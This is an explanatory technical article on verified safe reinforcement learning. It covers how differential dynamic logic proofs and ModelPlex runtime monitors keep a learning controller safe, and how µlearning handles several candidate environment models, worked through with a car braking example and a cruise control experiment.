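# Verified safe reinforcement learning with several candidate environment models

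## How can a learning agent be provably safe when its environment is known?

Verified safe reinforcement learning combines reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to control something, with formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system never enters certain states. The combination lets a program learn while taking only actions that have been proved safe. It is intended for machines that can do physical harm, such as cars, trains and aircraft. Each proof is about a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, so it holds for the real machine only as far as the model is right.

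Much of this work is by André Platzer and Nathan Fulton. Their *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) showed how to keep a learning agent safe when one correct model of its environment is available. Their *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the method to an agent that starts with several candidate models and discards those that observations contradict. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, by Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), replaced the list of candidates with numerical bounds that tighten while the system runs.

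### Learning by trial and error

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment (for a car, its speed and its distance from the next obstacle), picks an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. A rule that assigns an action to each state is called a policy, and the agent tries to find one that collects as much reward as possible over time. It needs no prior knowledge of how the environment turns actions into new states. Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms, keeps a table that estimates, for every pair of state and action, the reward that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less. The agent corrects these estimates as it acts, one entry per step. To fill the table, it has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, which is called exploration.

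An agent that learns only from reward finds out that driving at full throttle towards a wall is a mistake by hitting the wall, and a heavy penalty for crashes does not prevent the first one. Such a crash is harmless in a simulator but not on a road. Industry standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles require strong evidence of safety before deployment, according to *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In *Safe AI for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines under computer control), Fulton and Platzer call it completely infeasible to establish the safety of a self-driving car statistically by testing.

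One approach is to leave the learner unverified and check each action before the machine carries it out. Verifying only the finished policy would leave training unprotected, and the policy may be far too large to write into a proof. Written out explicitly, the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X would have had about half a trillion cases (Platzer 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

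### Hybrid systems and their logic

A car's position and speed change continuously, while its control software changes the acceleration in jumps, a few times per second. A hybrid system is a model that combines discrete control decisions like these with continuous motion that follows differential equations. Platzer writes hybrid systems as hybrid programs, in a small programming language where a differential equation is a statement.

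| Hybrid program | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Gives x the value of e |
| `x := *` | Gives x an arbitrary real number |
| `?Q` | Continues if Q is true, otherwise discards the run |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | Lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| `α ; β` | Runs α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |

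Several of these statements allow more than one outcome. The program `α ∪ β` may run either `α` or `β`, and a differential equation may stop at any moment. This is deliberate, because a proof about such a program covers every possible outcome. *Safe AI for CPS* defends this worst-case standard by arguing that it isn't safe to ignore a disturbance with a 5% probability, since it may still occur at some point on a long drive.

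A state assigns a real number to every variable, and the meaning of a program α, written ⟦α⟧, is the set of pairs (s, t) such that α can lead from state s to state t. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving that a hybrid system never leaves its safe states. It adds two expressions to ordinary arithmetic and logic. The formula [α]φ is true in a state if φ is true after every run of α from that state, and ⟨α⟩φ is true if φ is true after at least one such run.

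A safety claim in dL has the shape

```
init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe
```

The formula means that if init is true now, safe will be true however many times the controller acts and the physics responds. The condition init describes the starting states that the claim covers. The program ctrl is the controller's decision, which takes no time. The program plant (the engineering term for the physical process under control) contains the differential equations. The star repeats the pair any number of times. Because the equations may stop at any moment, the square brackets also require safe to hold between control decisions.

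### A car and an obstacle

As an example, a car drives in a straight line towards a fixed obstacle at speed v and distance d. At least once every T = 0.5 seconds, the controller chooses whether to brake at rate b or speed up at A = 2 m/s². The calculations use b = 8 m/s², roughly what good brakes achieve on a dry road. Feng and colleagues use the same model for a train that has to stop before the end of its permitted track.

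```
init  ≡ A > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2b)
ctrl  ≡ a := −b  ∪  (?(d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)); a := A)
plant ≡ t := 0; {d' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
safe  ≡ d ≥ 0
```

The variable t is a clock that forces the physics to hand back control after at most T seconds. The condition v ≥ 0 is there because brakes do not push a car backwards. (A model for real use would add a third choice, a := 0, for a car that is standing still. The arithmetic below stays the same.)

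The condition in init, d ≥ v²/(2b), holds exactly when the car can stop in time. A car that brakes at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with b = 8 m/s², that distance is 400/16 = 25 m.

Speeding up needs more room, because the controller may not get another turn for T seconds. In that time the car covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches speed v + AT, from which it must still be able to stop. Adding the two distances gives the test in front of a := A:

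d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

At 20 m/s this comes to 10 + 0.25 + 441/16, or about 37.8 m. A car 30 m from the obstacle could still stop, since braking from 20 m/s takes 25 m. But if it speeds up for half a second, it will be 19.75 m from the obstacle at 21 m/s and need 27.6 m to stop. Even with full braking from there, it would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

This controller's loop can repeat any number of times, so its safety proof uses induction. The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, that implies safety, and that every round of the loop preserves. The stopping condition d ≥ v²/(2b) works as the invariant. It is part of init, and it implies the safety condition d ≥ 0 because v²/(2b) is never negative. The safety condition itself is too weak, since a car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies it but crashes in the next round whatever the controller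 does. The remaining step is to show that each branch of the controller preserves the stopping condition.

- If the car brakes for s seconds, its speed becomes v − bs and its distance d − vs + bs²/2. Substituting both into d − v²/(2b) makes every term with s cancel. The spare distance is the same after braking as before, so if it was not negative, it still is not.
- If the car speeds up for s seconds, the spare distance becomes d − (vs + As²/2 + (v + As)²/(2b)). The bracket grows with s, so the worst case is s = T, and for s = T the controller's test guarantees that the result is not negative.

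Engineers carry out such proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. The prover breaks a formula about a program into formulas about its parts until only real arithmetic is left, for which decision procedures exist. No algorithm can do this for every hybrid program, so a person often supplies the invariant. For a similar car model, Fulton and Platzer need a script of three commands: assume the initial condition, use the stopping condition as the invariant, and run the automation on what remains. According to Platzer, the prover's soundness depends on under 2,000 lines of its code.

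The proof covers every controller that speeds up only when the test allows it, no matter when it brakes. A control envelope is the set of actions that a proof shows to be safe in each state, and a learner may choose any of them. At 20 m/s and 30 m the car's envelope contains only braking, and at 20 m/s and 50 m it contains both braking and speeding up. Braking requires no test, so this envelope is never empty.

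### From the proof to two runtime checks

Everything so far concerns symbols. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) connects them to a running machine by turning a proved dL formula into checks that a computer can evaluate while the machine operates, along with a proof that the checks are correct.

ModelPlex checks whether the model could have produced the measured change of state. In dL, this check is a diamond formula that consists of ⟨{ctrl; plant}*⟩ followed by the statement that each variable now has its newly measured value. It is true exactly when at least one run of the model leads from the old state to the new one. Monitoring d ≥ 0 would raise the alarm only after the crash, and monitoring the stopping condition would raise it only when the car can no longer stop.

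A computer cannot evaluate that formula quickly, because it contains a loop, choices and differential equations. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance:

1. It replaces the loop with a single round, since the monitor will run again in every round anyway.
2. It turns each choice into an "or" and each test into a condition that must be true.
3. It replaces the differential equations with their solution, and takes the elapsed time from the clock.
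4. It eliminates whatever quantifiers remain, which leaves equations and inequalities between measured numbers.

The prover cannot establish these last formulas beforehand because they depend on what happens on the road. The machine checks them as it goes, and each successful check completes the proof for that step. Eliminating quantifiers, the computationally demanding step, happens before the machine moves. Evaluating the finished formula takes time proportional to its length.

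Applied to the controller alone, the method yields the controller monitor, a runtime check that a proposed action lies inside the model's control envelope. For the car, with a⁺ as the acceleration that the learner proposes, it reads:

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ d⁺ = d ∧ v⁺ = v ∧
( a⁺ = −b  ∨  (a⁺ = A ∧ d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)) )
```

The equations d⁺ = d and v⁺ = v require the controller to leave the distance and speed unchanged and set only the acceleration.

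Applied to the whole round, physics included, the method yields the model monitor, a runtime check that an observed change of state is one the model allows. Here the plus sign marks the values at the end of the round:

```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ v⁺ ≥ 0 ∧
v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ ∧ d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − a⁺(t⁺)²/2 ∧
( a⁺ = −b  ∨  (a⁺ = A ∧ d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)) )
```

Suppose the car brakes for half a second from 20 m/s at a distance of 50 m. The model monitor accepts only a new speed of 16 m/s and a new distance of 41 m. If the sensors report 18 m/s and 40.5 m, the check fails because the brakes slowed the car at 4 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² in the model. Real sensors are never this exact, so practical monitors need some tolerance to keep false alarms rare.

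Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the first state satisfies init and every pair of consecutive states passes the model monitor, then all of those states are safe. They also proved that if an action passes the controller monitor in a state where the loop invariant is true, the invariant stays true after the action and the physics can continue as the model describes.

### A learner inside the envelope

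Justified Speculative Control (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) adds both monitors to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. At each step, the method uses the model monitor to check the last change of state. If the check succeeds, the learner uses its own strategy to choose among the actions that the controller monitor accepts. If the check fails, the learner may choose any action. The environment then produces a new state, and the learner updates its table or neural network.

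The safety guarantee requires the model to be accurate in a precise sense. Let E(s, u) be the state that the real environment produces after the agent takes action u in state s. The model is accurate if, whenever ctrl allows u in s, plant allows the system to move from the state just after the decision to E(s, u). In the car example, the real car must brake at exactly the rate b and accelerate at exactly the rate A, and its controller must run at least every T seconds. The agent must also observe the whole state.

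By the theorem, if init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe has a proof and the model is accurate, every state the learner reaches is safe. The argument is an induction that reuses the loop invariant from the original proof.

1. The first state satisfies init, so the invariant is true there.
2. Suppose the invariant is true in the state at step i. Because the model is accurate, the last change of state passed the model monitor (provided the monitor raises no false alarms), so the learner had to choose an action that the controller monitor accepts. The decision is therefore one that ctrl allows.
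3. Because the model is accurate, the response of the environment is one that plant allows. The step from i to i + 1 is then a run of ctrl; plant, and the proof has already shown that every such run preserves the invariant.
4. The invariant implies safe, in this state and in every later one.

None of these steps depends on the reward, the table or how the learner chooses among the permitted actions. The theorem therefore covers any reinforcement learning algorithm, including a badly tuned one that learns nothing useful. It also covers every step of training, whereas checking the finished policy could not show that the agent was safe while learning.

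Fulton and Platzer extend the guarantee to the use of the learned policy after training, provided the designer also supplies a fallback policy already known to be safe. The fallback is needed because the machine may later meet states that training never visited, for which the learned policy has no tested action.

An engineer could also train without a monitor and add one only at deployment. Platzer considers this simpler but likely to give worse performance, because the learned policy would face vetoes it never encountered in training. Training with a monitor gives the learner an immediate signal when an action could lead to trouble, so it need not wait for an accident and trace the cause back. But he notes that the learner may come to rely on the monitor, and that it cannot discover good behaviour outside the envelope unless a simulator lets it explore there.

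### What is left to learn

Learning is still useful with a verified controller because the envelope specifies which actions are permitted but doesn't rank them. A car that always brakes satisfies the theorem but never reaches its destination. In the cruise control model that Fulton and Platzer used in 2018, the verified controller may widen the gap to the car ahead forever, which is safe but defeats the purpose of following it. Wherever the obstacle is far enough away, the car in the example has two permitted actions every half second, so a minute of driving can contain up to 2¹²⁰ different permitted sequences, which vary in speed, fuel use and passenger comfort. Reinforcement learning uses a reward to choose among them. For their train, Feng and colleagues suggest a learned controller that optimizes speed, energy use and passenger comfort while the monitor blocks any acceleration that would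 bring the train too close to the end of its track.

The main attraction of this approach is that a designer can change the reward, for example to make a car's ride smoother, without changing the proof. A mistake in the reward can make the car unpleasant to ride in, but it cannot cause a crash if the environment is modelled accurately.

### One model has to be right

All of this depends on the accuracy of a single model, and proving more theorems about that model does not make it more accurate. Platzer gives the example of an engineer who renames a verified model of a bouncing ball from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and runs the proof again. The proof still succeeds, but it does not make any car safer. His verified model is not even a good model of a ball, because its proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

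A single wrong number in the model can lead to a crash. Suppose the proof for the car uses b = 8 m/s², but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, the car can still stop, because braking takes 50 m. But the controller monitor also permits speeding up, because its formula requires only 37.8 m. If the learner speeds up, half a second later the car is 49.75 m from the obstacle at 21 m/s and needs about 55 m to stop. Even if it brakes from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s.

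The model monitor does not prevent this collision. The car sped up at 2 m/s², as the model predicted, so that step passed the check. The car does not deviate from the model until the first braking step, and by then no action can avoid the collision.

A cautious designer could assume b = 4 from the outset. The same proof would work, and the car would be safe on both wet and dry roads. But at 20 m/s it would need more than 65 m of clear road before speeding up, even on dry days, when 38 m would be enough.

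## How does the agent stay safe while it does not know which model is true?

A designer who does not know whether the road will be wet or dry can verify the car twice, once with b = 4 m/s² and once with b = 8 m/s², and give the agent both results. The agent then takes only actions that both proofs allow. When the car's behaviour contradicts one model, the agent discards it and continues with the other. Model update learning, or µlearning, applies this idea to any finite list of models. Fulton and Platzer published the algorithm and its safety theorem in 2019, a year after sketching it in *Safe AI for CPS*.

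The candidate models that no observation has yet contradicted form the surviving set. The agent stays safe if one of the candidates is accurate, even if the agent does not know which one.

### What a candidate consists of

Fulton and Platzer define a candidate, which they call a monitored model, as a triple (m, cm, mm). The component m is a proved dL formula of the form init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe. The other two are the monitors that ModelPlex derives from it:

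- The controller monitor cm takes a state s and an action a. If cm(s, a) is true, then ctrl can lead from s to a(s), the state immediately after the decision.
- The model monitor mm takes a state s, an action a and the next state s⁺. If mm(s, a, s⁺) is true, then the model can produce the change from s to s⁺ when the agent takes action a.

Both guarantees hold in only one direction, so a monitor may reject something that its model allows. The safety proof below depends on which monitor does this.

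The definition also requires that ctrl contains no loop and that the box is the only modality in m. One control step is then a single pass through the controller, and init and safe are plain statements about the numbers in a state. The safety theorem applies to models with a clock that restarts at every control step. The clock reading distinguishes half a second of braking at 4 m/s² from a quarter of a second at 8 m/s², which both reduce speed from 10 to 8 m/s.

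All candidates must share one list of actions, because the agent has to ask every one of them about the same action. In the earlier car model, braking meant a := −b. Three candidates with different values of b would therefore have three different braking actions and none in common. To avoid this, the models can describe the pedals. Let c = 1 stand for pressing the accelerator and c = 0 for pressing the brake:

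```
ctrl  ≡ c := 0  ∪  (?(d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)); c := 1)
plant ≡ t := 0; {d' = −v, v' = cA − (1 − c)b, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
```

Every candidate model now has the same two actions, but the models differ in the deceleration they predict after c = 0 and in the distance they require before c = 1.

Candidate models can differ in more than the value of a parameter. Fulton and Platzer first presented the algorithm as a tool for behavioural decision making, which is the part of a self-driving car's software that recognises the current situation and switches to the matching way of driving. The car might be following a lane, changing lanes or negotiating an intersection, and each situation can have its own differential equations, controller and proof.

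The list of candidate models has to be finite. If a candidate left b as an unknown number, the agent would have to check each action against infinitely many values. Fulton and Platzer note that this check is impossible in general without further assumptions about the range of the parameters. The two standard remedies they name are to pick a finite set of values in advance or to identify the value at runtime.

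### The algorithm

In the notation used here, the basic µlearning algorithm reads:

```
survivors := all candidates
s := initial state
until the episode ends:
    allowed := all actions a for which cm(s, a) is true in every survivor
    a := learner's choice from allowed
    (s⁺, reward) := environment's response to a in state s
    learner updates its table or network with (s, a, s⁺, reward)
    survivors := all survivors for which mm(s, a, s⁺) is true
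    s := s⁺
```

At each step, the agent asks the controller monitor of every surviving model about every action and keeps the actions that all of them accept. The learner picks one by whatever strategy it uses. The car then moves, the sensors report the new state, and the learner adjusts its estimates. Finally, the agent passes the old state, the action and the new state to each model monitor and drops every model whose monitor returns false. (In the published listing this happens at the start of the next round, before the agent selects the allowed actions, which comes to the same thing.)

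As in the single-model method, this loop works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The basic version uses the candidate models only to filter out unsafe actions, not to predict what will happen or estimate rewards. The agent learns from what the real environment does, whichever candidate turns out to be right.

The extra computation at each step is small. With three candidate models and two actions, the computer evaluates six controller monitors and three model monitors, each of which is an arithmetic formula.

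### A run with three braking rates

Suppose the designer has verified three candidate models, with b = 2 m/s² for snow, 4 m/s² for a wet road and 8 m/s² for a dry road. As before, A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. The car starts 28 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. The road is wet, so b is actually 4 m/s², but the agent does not know this.

| Time | Distance | Speed | Surviving models | Distance needed to speed up (b = 2 / 4 / 8) | Action |
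|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 28 m | 10 m/s | 2, 4, 8 | 35.5 / 20.4 / 12.8 m | brake |
| 0.5 s | 23.5 m | 8 m/s | 4 | 24.5 / 14.4 / 9.3 m | speed up |
| 1.0 s | 19.25 m | 9 m/s | 4 | 29.8 / 17.3 / 11.0 m | speed up |
| 1.5 s | 14.5 m | 10 m/s | 4 | 35.5 / 20.4 / 12.8 m | brake |

At the start, the models with b = 4 and b = 8 both permit speeding up, since 28 m is more than either requires. The model with b = 2 requires 35.5 m, so it permits only braking. Braking is the only action that all three models permit, so the learner must brake.

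The three models predict different results from half a second of braking:

- With b = 2, the car would be at 23.25 m with a speed of 9 m/s.
- With b = 4, it would be at 23.5 m with a speed of 8 m/s.
- With b = 8, it would be at 24 m with a speed of 6 m/s.

The sensors measure a distance of 23.5 m and a speed of 8 m/s. The model monitors for b = 2 and b = 8 fail, so only the model with b = 4 remains. Under this model, speeding up requires 14.4 m, so the learner may now choose either pedal. If the model with b = 2 were still a candidate, speeding up would require 24.5 m, and the car would have to brake for another half second.

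In this run the learner speeds up twice. At 1.5 s the car is 14.5 m from the obstacle, but speeding up again would require 20.4 m under the surviving model, so the car brakes. At its real braking rate of 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m and stops 2 m from the obstacle.

Speeding up at the start would have revealed nothing about the brakes, because all three models predict the same motion when the driver presses the accelerator. If the car had started 60 m away, speeding up would have been allowed under all three models, and a learner that did so would not have ruled out any of them half a second later. The agent learns which model is true only if it happens to take an action for which the models predict different results. Fulton and Platzer also have a version of the algorithm that seeks out such actions, but safety does not depend on it.

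The same procedure prevents the wet-road crash described earlier, in which a car with a single model of b = 8 sped up 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. If that car has both b = 4 and b = 8 as candidates, it has to brake, because speeding up would require 65.4 m under b = 4. Half a second later the car is travelling at 18 m/s, where b = 8 predicted 16 m/s, so the agent drops b = 8. The car can then stop with 10 m to spare. If the road is dry, the first braking step rules out b = 4 instead. The car can then use the shorter distances of the dry-road model, unlike the car whose cautious designer assumed only b = 4.

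### Every surviving model has a veto

The agent takes an action only if it passes the monitors of all plausible models, rather than relying on the most likely model or a majority vote. In slides for a talk on this work, Fulton and Platzer call this filter the "monitor conjunction of all plausible models".

Choosing actions by a majority of the models would be dangerous. When the car is 28 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, speeding up is allowed under two of the three models. If the road were covered in snow and the car sped up, half a second later it would be 22.75 m from the obstacle and moving at 11 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s², it would need 30.25 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s.

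Weighing the models by probability has the same weakness. Suppose the designer believes there is a 1% chance of snow. An agent that maximised its expected reward might accept that risk, and over enough drives it would crash. µlearning does not take the models' probabilities as input. Until an observation contradicts the snow model, that model restricts the agent exactly as much as if snow were certain. Fulton and Platzer apply the same worst-case standard to disturbances within a single model.

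Let Mon be the set of surviving models, and let cm(s) be the set of actions that a model's controller monitor accepts in state s. The agent chooses from the intersection of the sets cm(s) over all models in Mon. If the true model m\* is in Mon, this intersection lies inside its set cm\*(s), so the true model permits every action the agent can choose. Adding wrong models to the list can only make the intersection smaller, so it never lets an unsafe action through.

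The drawback is that an implausible candidate restricts the agent just as much as a plausible one. With the snow model added to the other two, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs a distance of 35.5 m instead of 20.4 m before it may speed up, and this restriction lasts until the car first brakes. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the combined constraint is often restrictive. In the worst case, the surviving models might have no permitted action in common, and the theorem assumes that this never happens.

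In the car example, the model with the lowest braking rate is always the strictest, so the agent could get the same result by assuming the lowest surviving value of b. This works because the three models can be ranked by strictness. If one model has an obstacle drifting to the left and another has it drifting to the right, neither is stricter in every state. µlearning does not need a ranking because it checks all the monitors every time.

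### The definitions behind the theorem

A µlearning process consists of three sequences, namely the states S₀, S₁, …, the actions U₀, U₁, … and the surviving sets Mon₀, Mon₁, …. The first surviving set, Mon₀, is the full list of candidates M. The environment is a function E that determines each next state, S_{i+1} = E(S_i, U_i). The sequences must meet three conditions:

1. In every state S_i, there is at least one action that all models in Mon_i accept.
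2. The agent's action is one of these, so cm(S_i, U_i) is true for every model in Mon_i.
3. If a model is in Mon_i and its monitor accepts the observed change, so that mm(S_i, U_i, S_{i+1}) is true, then the model is also in Mon_{i+1}.

(The published definition numbers the actions in condition 2 one step later, but the listing makes the intended order clear.)

Condition 3 forbids the agent from dropping a model without cause, but the definition doesn't require it to drop a model that has been falsified. An agent that kept every candidate forever would also be safe as long as condition 1 held. The agent drops falsified models so that it has more actions to choose from, and because a model that no longer describes the car may eventually block every action.

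A candidate m\* in Mon₀, with controller ctrl\* and physics plant\*, is an accurate model if it has a proof and if, for every state s and action u,

(s, u(s)) ∈ ⟦ctrl\*⟧ implies (u(s), E(s, u)) ∈ ⟦plant\*⟧.

The single-model method of 2018 required its model to meet this condition. With µlearning, only one model on the list has to meet it, and the others may be wrong in any way.

A model is accurate if the states it allows include the one that really occurs. This condition is easier to meet than exact prediction, because no real car brakes at exactly 4 m/s². Fulton and Platzer give a car model that adds an unknown disturbance to the acceleration. The disturbance can take any value between two bounds, and the controller assumes the worst one. If the brakes nominally deliver 4 m/s² and the disturbance is at most 0.5 m/s² either way, the controller has to plan for 3.5 m/s². The stopping distance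 from 10 m/s rises from 12.5 m to 14.3 m, and the model monitor accepts any deceleration between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s².

Several candidates can therefore be accurate at once, and this can hurt performance. Suppose a designer adds a fourth candidate to the three braking rates, in which b may be anything from 2 to 8 m/s². This model is accurate on all three roads, so the theorem applies whatever the weather. But no braking measurement on those roads can rule it out, and its controller has to plan for b = 2, so the car would always drive as if on snow. Several narrow candidates that together cover the possibilities work better than a single wide one.

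### The safety theorem and its proof

The theorem states that if a µlearning process has an accurate model, every state it reaches is safe. Fulton and Platzer prove it by induction in the preprint of their paper but omit the proof from the conference version. The proof below follows theirs, with one change explained afterwards.

Let m\* be the accurate model, and suppose that the starting state S₀ satisfies its initial condition, init\*. The proof shows that two things are true at every step i:

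- The accurate model is still in the surviving set, so m\* ∈ Mon_i.
- The history so far is a possible run of the accurate model, so (S₀, S_i) ∈ ⟦{ctrl\*; plant\*}\*⟧.

At the start, the accurate model is on the original list, so m\* ∈ Mon₀. The model can lead from S₀ to S₀ because the star operator allows zero repetitions.

**Step.** Assume both statements for step i.

1. The agent takes action U_i. Since m\* is in Mon_i, condition 2 implies that cm\*(S_i, U_i) is true. By the guarantee for controller monitors, ctrl\* can lead from S_i to U_i(S_i), the state just after the decision.
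2. Since m\* is accurate and its controller permits U_i, its physics allows the real response. So plant\* can lead from U_i(S_i) to S_{i+1}.
3. Together, these make one more round of ctrl\*; plant\*. Added to the run that led from S₀ to S_i, it gives a run from S₀ to S_{i+1}, which is the second statement for step i + 1.
4. The change from S_i to S_{i+1} is one that m\* allows, so its model monitor accepts it. By condition 3, the agent keeps m\*, which is the first statement for step i + 1.

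**Conclusion.** The formula init\* → [{ctrl\*; plant\*}\*] safe has a proof. Its box means that safe is true after every run of the model from a state that satisfies init\*. S₀ is such a state, and every S_i is the end of a run from S₀, so every S_i is safe.

The published proof carries forward only the statement that S_i is safe, which is too weak to serve as a loop invariant and so does not support the next step. Tracing the run back to S₀ fixes the proof. It also shows that the starting state must satisfy the accurate model's initial condition, a requirement missing from the published definition of an accurate model. For example, a car that starts 28 m from an obstacle at 12 m/s needs 36 m to stop on snow, so no algorithm can keep it safe if the snow model is the true one.

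Step 1 uses the guarantee that comes with every controller monitor. A controller monitor that rejects too many actions limits the agent but keeps it safe. Step 4 needs the model monitor of m\* to accept every change that m\* allows, which is the converse of the guarantee stated earlier. If this monitor raises a false alarm, the agent may discard the true model, and the proof then no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer point out that ModelPlex may produce such overly cautious monitors if it simplifies a formula by steps that do not preserve equivalence.

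The proof uses only two facts: the accurate model, m\*, is in the surviving set, and the agent takes only actions that every model in the set allows. The agent's safety therefore doesn't depend on knowing which model is m\*, how many wrong models remain, or how long they last. For example, a car that has never braked and still has all its candidate models has the same safety guarantee as one that has ruled out every model but m\*.

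### Why dropping a model does not endanger the others

When the agent drops a model, it gains actions that this model had ruled out. The car is still in a state that is safe under the remaining models, because every earlier action had to be safe under those models too.

If the starting state satisfied the initial condition of every surviving model, the agent is always inside the safe regions of all of them, whether or not they are true. Each surviving model has been on the list from the start, so its controller monitor has accepted every action the agent took. Its model monitor has accepted every change of state, or the agent would have dropped the model. By the guarantees for the two monitors, the whole history is therefore a possible run of that model. Its loop invariant is then true now, and its proof covers whatever its controller permits next.

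The proof and monitors for one model do not refer to any other model. For example, the proof for b = 4 does not mention b = 2, and the monitors for b = 4 do not change when the agent drops b = 2. The agent can then choose from a larger set of actions, but the monitors of every remaining model still allow each of them.

Once the agent drops a model, however, it is no longer guaranteed to be safe if that model turns out to be true. In the example run, the car is 19.25 m from the obstacle at 9 m/s after one second. On snow it would need 20.25 m to stop. The agent could go there only because it had already ruled out snow. If the road ahead turned out to be covered in snow, putting the snow model back on the list would not restore that model's guarantee, because the car has already left the region its proof covers. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the accurate model stays accurate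 throughout the run.

### The cruise control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested µlearning in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, a system that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The state consists of the distance between the two cars and their relative speed, and the agent sets the acceleration. An unknown factor p distorts the effect of the command:

pos' = vel, vel' = p · acc

With p = 1 the car does exactly what the agent asks, and with p = 0.5 it accelerates and brakes half as hard. Each episode had a randomly selected p that stayed the same throughout. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps each. Since a value of p that is wrong in one episode may be right in the next, the agent has to start each episode with its full list of candidates.

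Fulton and Platzer compared µlearning with their 2018 method, Justified Speculative Control, which has a single model and lifts its restrictions when that model fails. µlearning never crashed, while the older method crashed 204 times, an average of about once every five episodes. µlearning also collected substantially more reward during training.

The older method was at a disadvantage in this task because its model was built for cars that respond exactly as commanded. If that model sets p = 1 and the true value is different, the car's motion contradicts the model as soon as the car accelerates or brakes, and the learner is then allowed to take any action. µlearning had a verified controller for the distorted dynamics and only had to find the right value of p. The published graph contains only the two learning methods. A comparison with one fixed model that assumed the worst value of p would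 have shown how much the agent gained by learning which model was true.

Finding p is also easy here. Under a constant command, the relative speed changes by p · acc · t in t seconds. In a simulation without sensor noise, one step with a non-zero command is enough to determine p exactly, and every candidate with a different value fails its monitor at once. This is simpler than the braking example, where using the accelerator gave no information about the brakes. So the experiment shows that the method works when the models are easy to tell apart, but it provides little evidence about harder cases.

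The theorem predicts the absence of crashes, provided the true p was among the candidates. The simulation used the same equations that the designers had verified, so it could not test whether a real car would match any of the candidate models. It could test the implementation, which the proofs do not fully cover. The simulation used a "conservative discretization" of the hybrid systems, which replaces continuous motion with small steps. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors by hand from the C code that ModelPlex generates into Python. They mention an existing verified compilation pipeline that would remove both sources of error, but they used the Python prototype for convenience.

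The paper omits several details needed to judge the size of the effect. It does not report how many candidate values of p the agent had, the range from which the simulation drew p, the reward function, how much the results varied between training runs, or how quickly the agent eliminated wrong models. It also gives no figures for a second simulation, in which a car crosses an intersection and then has to avoid a pedestrian who may step into a crosswalk.

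### Tests since 2019

The cruise control experiment is early and small, with two state variables and one unknown number. More recent work has tested agents in more varied environments, but its methods have moved away from a list of candidate models.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses Safe-Gym, a set of simulated control tasks where the agent has to collect reward while avoiding unsafe states. Hidden parameters such as friction or gravity vary, and the agent has to infer their effect from what it observes. It predicts the next state with a weighted sum of pretrained neural networks, and recalculates the weights while it runs to fit its predictions to the latest observations. It has no differential equations or list of models.

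A filter then blocks actions whose predicted result comes too close to an unsafe state. It sets the safety margin by conformal prediction, which uses the size of past prediction errors to bound the next one. For example, to have 95% confidence after 99 predictions, the basic method takes the 95th smallest error as the margin. The basic method requires past and future errors to be statistically interchangeable, so the filter uses a variant that adjusts the margin as conditions change.

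Kwon and colleagues report fewer safety violations and a better trade-off between reward and safety than the methods they compared against, including with hidden parameters that the agent had not met in training. The filter added only a modest amount of computing time. Their method does not need a verified model, but its guarantee is much weaker than the µlearning theorem, which rules out every unsafe state if the environment matches one of the verified models. Kwon and colleagues only bound the average cost rate, which is the long-run share of steps that end in an unsafe state, and their bound depends on the prediction errors. If that rate were 1%, a car that decides twice a second could be in an unsafe state once every 50 seconds on average.

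Feng and colleagues stayed closer to Fulton and Platzer's approach, keeping the dL proofs and the controller monitors. They tested their framework on four case studies, including a train that learns to drive on a fixed circuit. They describe finite families of models as a limited way to express the designer's uncertainty. Their theorem allows a small probability of failure over the whole run, which the designer sets in advance, typically at about one in a million.

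## Where do the candidate models and their proofs come from?

µlearning starts from a finished list of candidates, each with its own proof. An engineer could write them all by hand, but models of similar cars have similar proofs, so most of that work would be repetition. Fulton and Platzer instead start from one verified model and apply small programs that change the model and its proof together. They call such a program a verification-preserving model update.

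### What an update does

A proof in KeYmaera X is a short script in a language called Bellerophon. For the braking car it reads:

```
implyR(1); loop(d ≥ v²/(2b), 1); onAll(master)
```

A verification-preserving model update takes a dL formula and its proof script, and returns a new formula and a new script that proves it. KeYmaera X checks the new script, so a bug in the update can cause a failed proof but not a false theorem.

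The definition doesn't require the new formula to express the same safety property as the old one. An update that replaced d ≥ 0 with d ≥ −5 would satisfy the definition, although the car could end up 5 m past the obstacle. Fulton and Platzer intend updates to preserve the original safety property, so whoever writes an update has to make sure it does.

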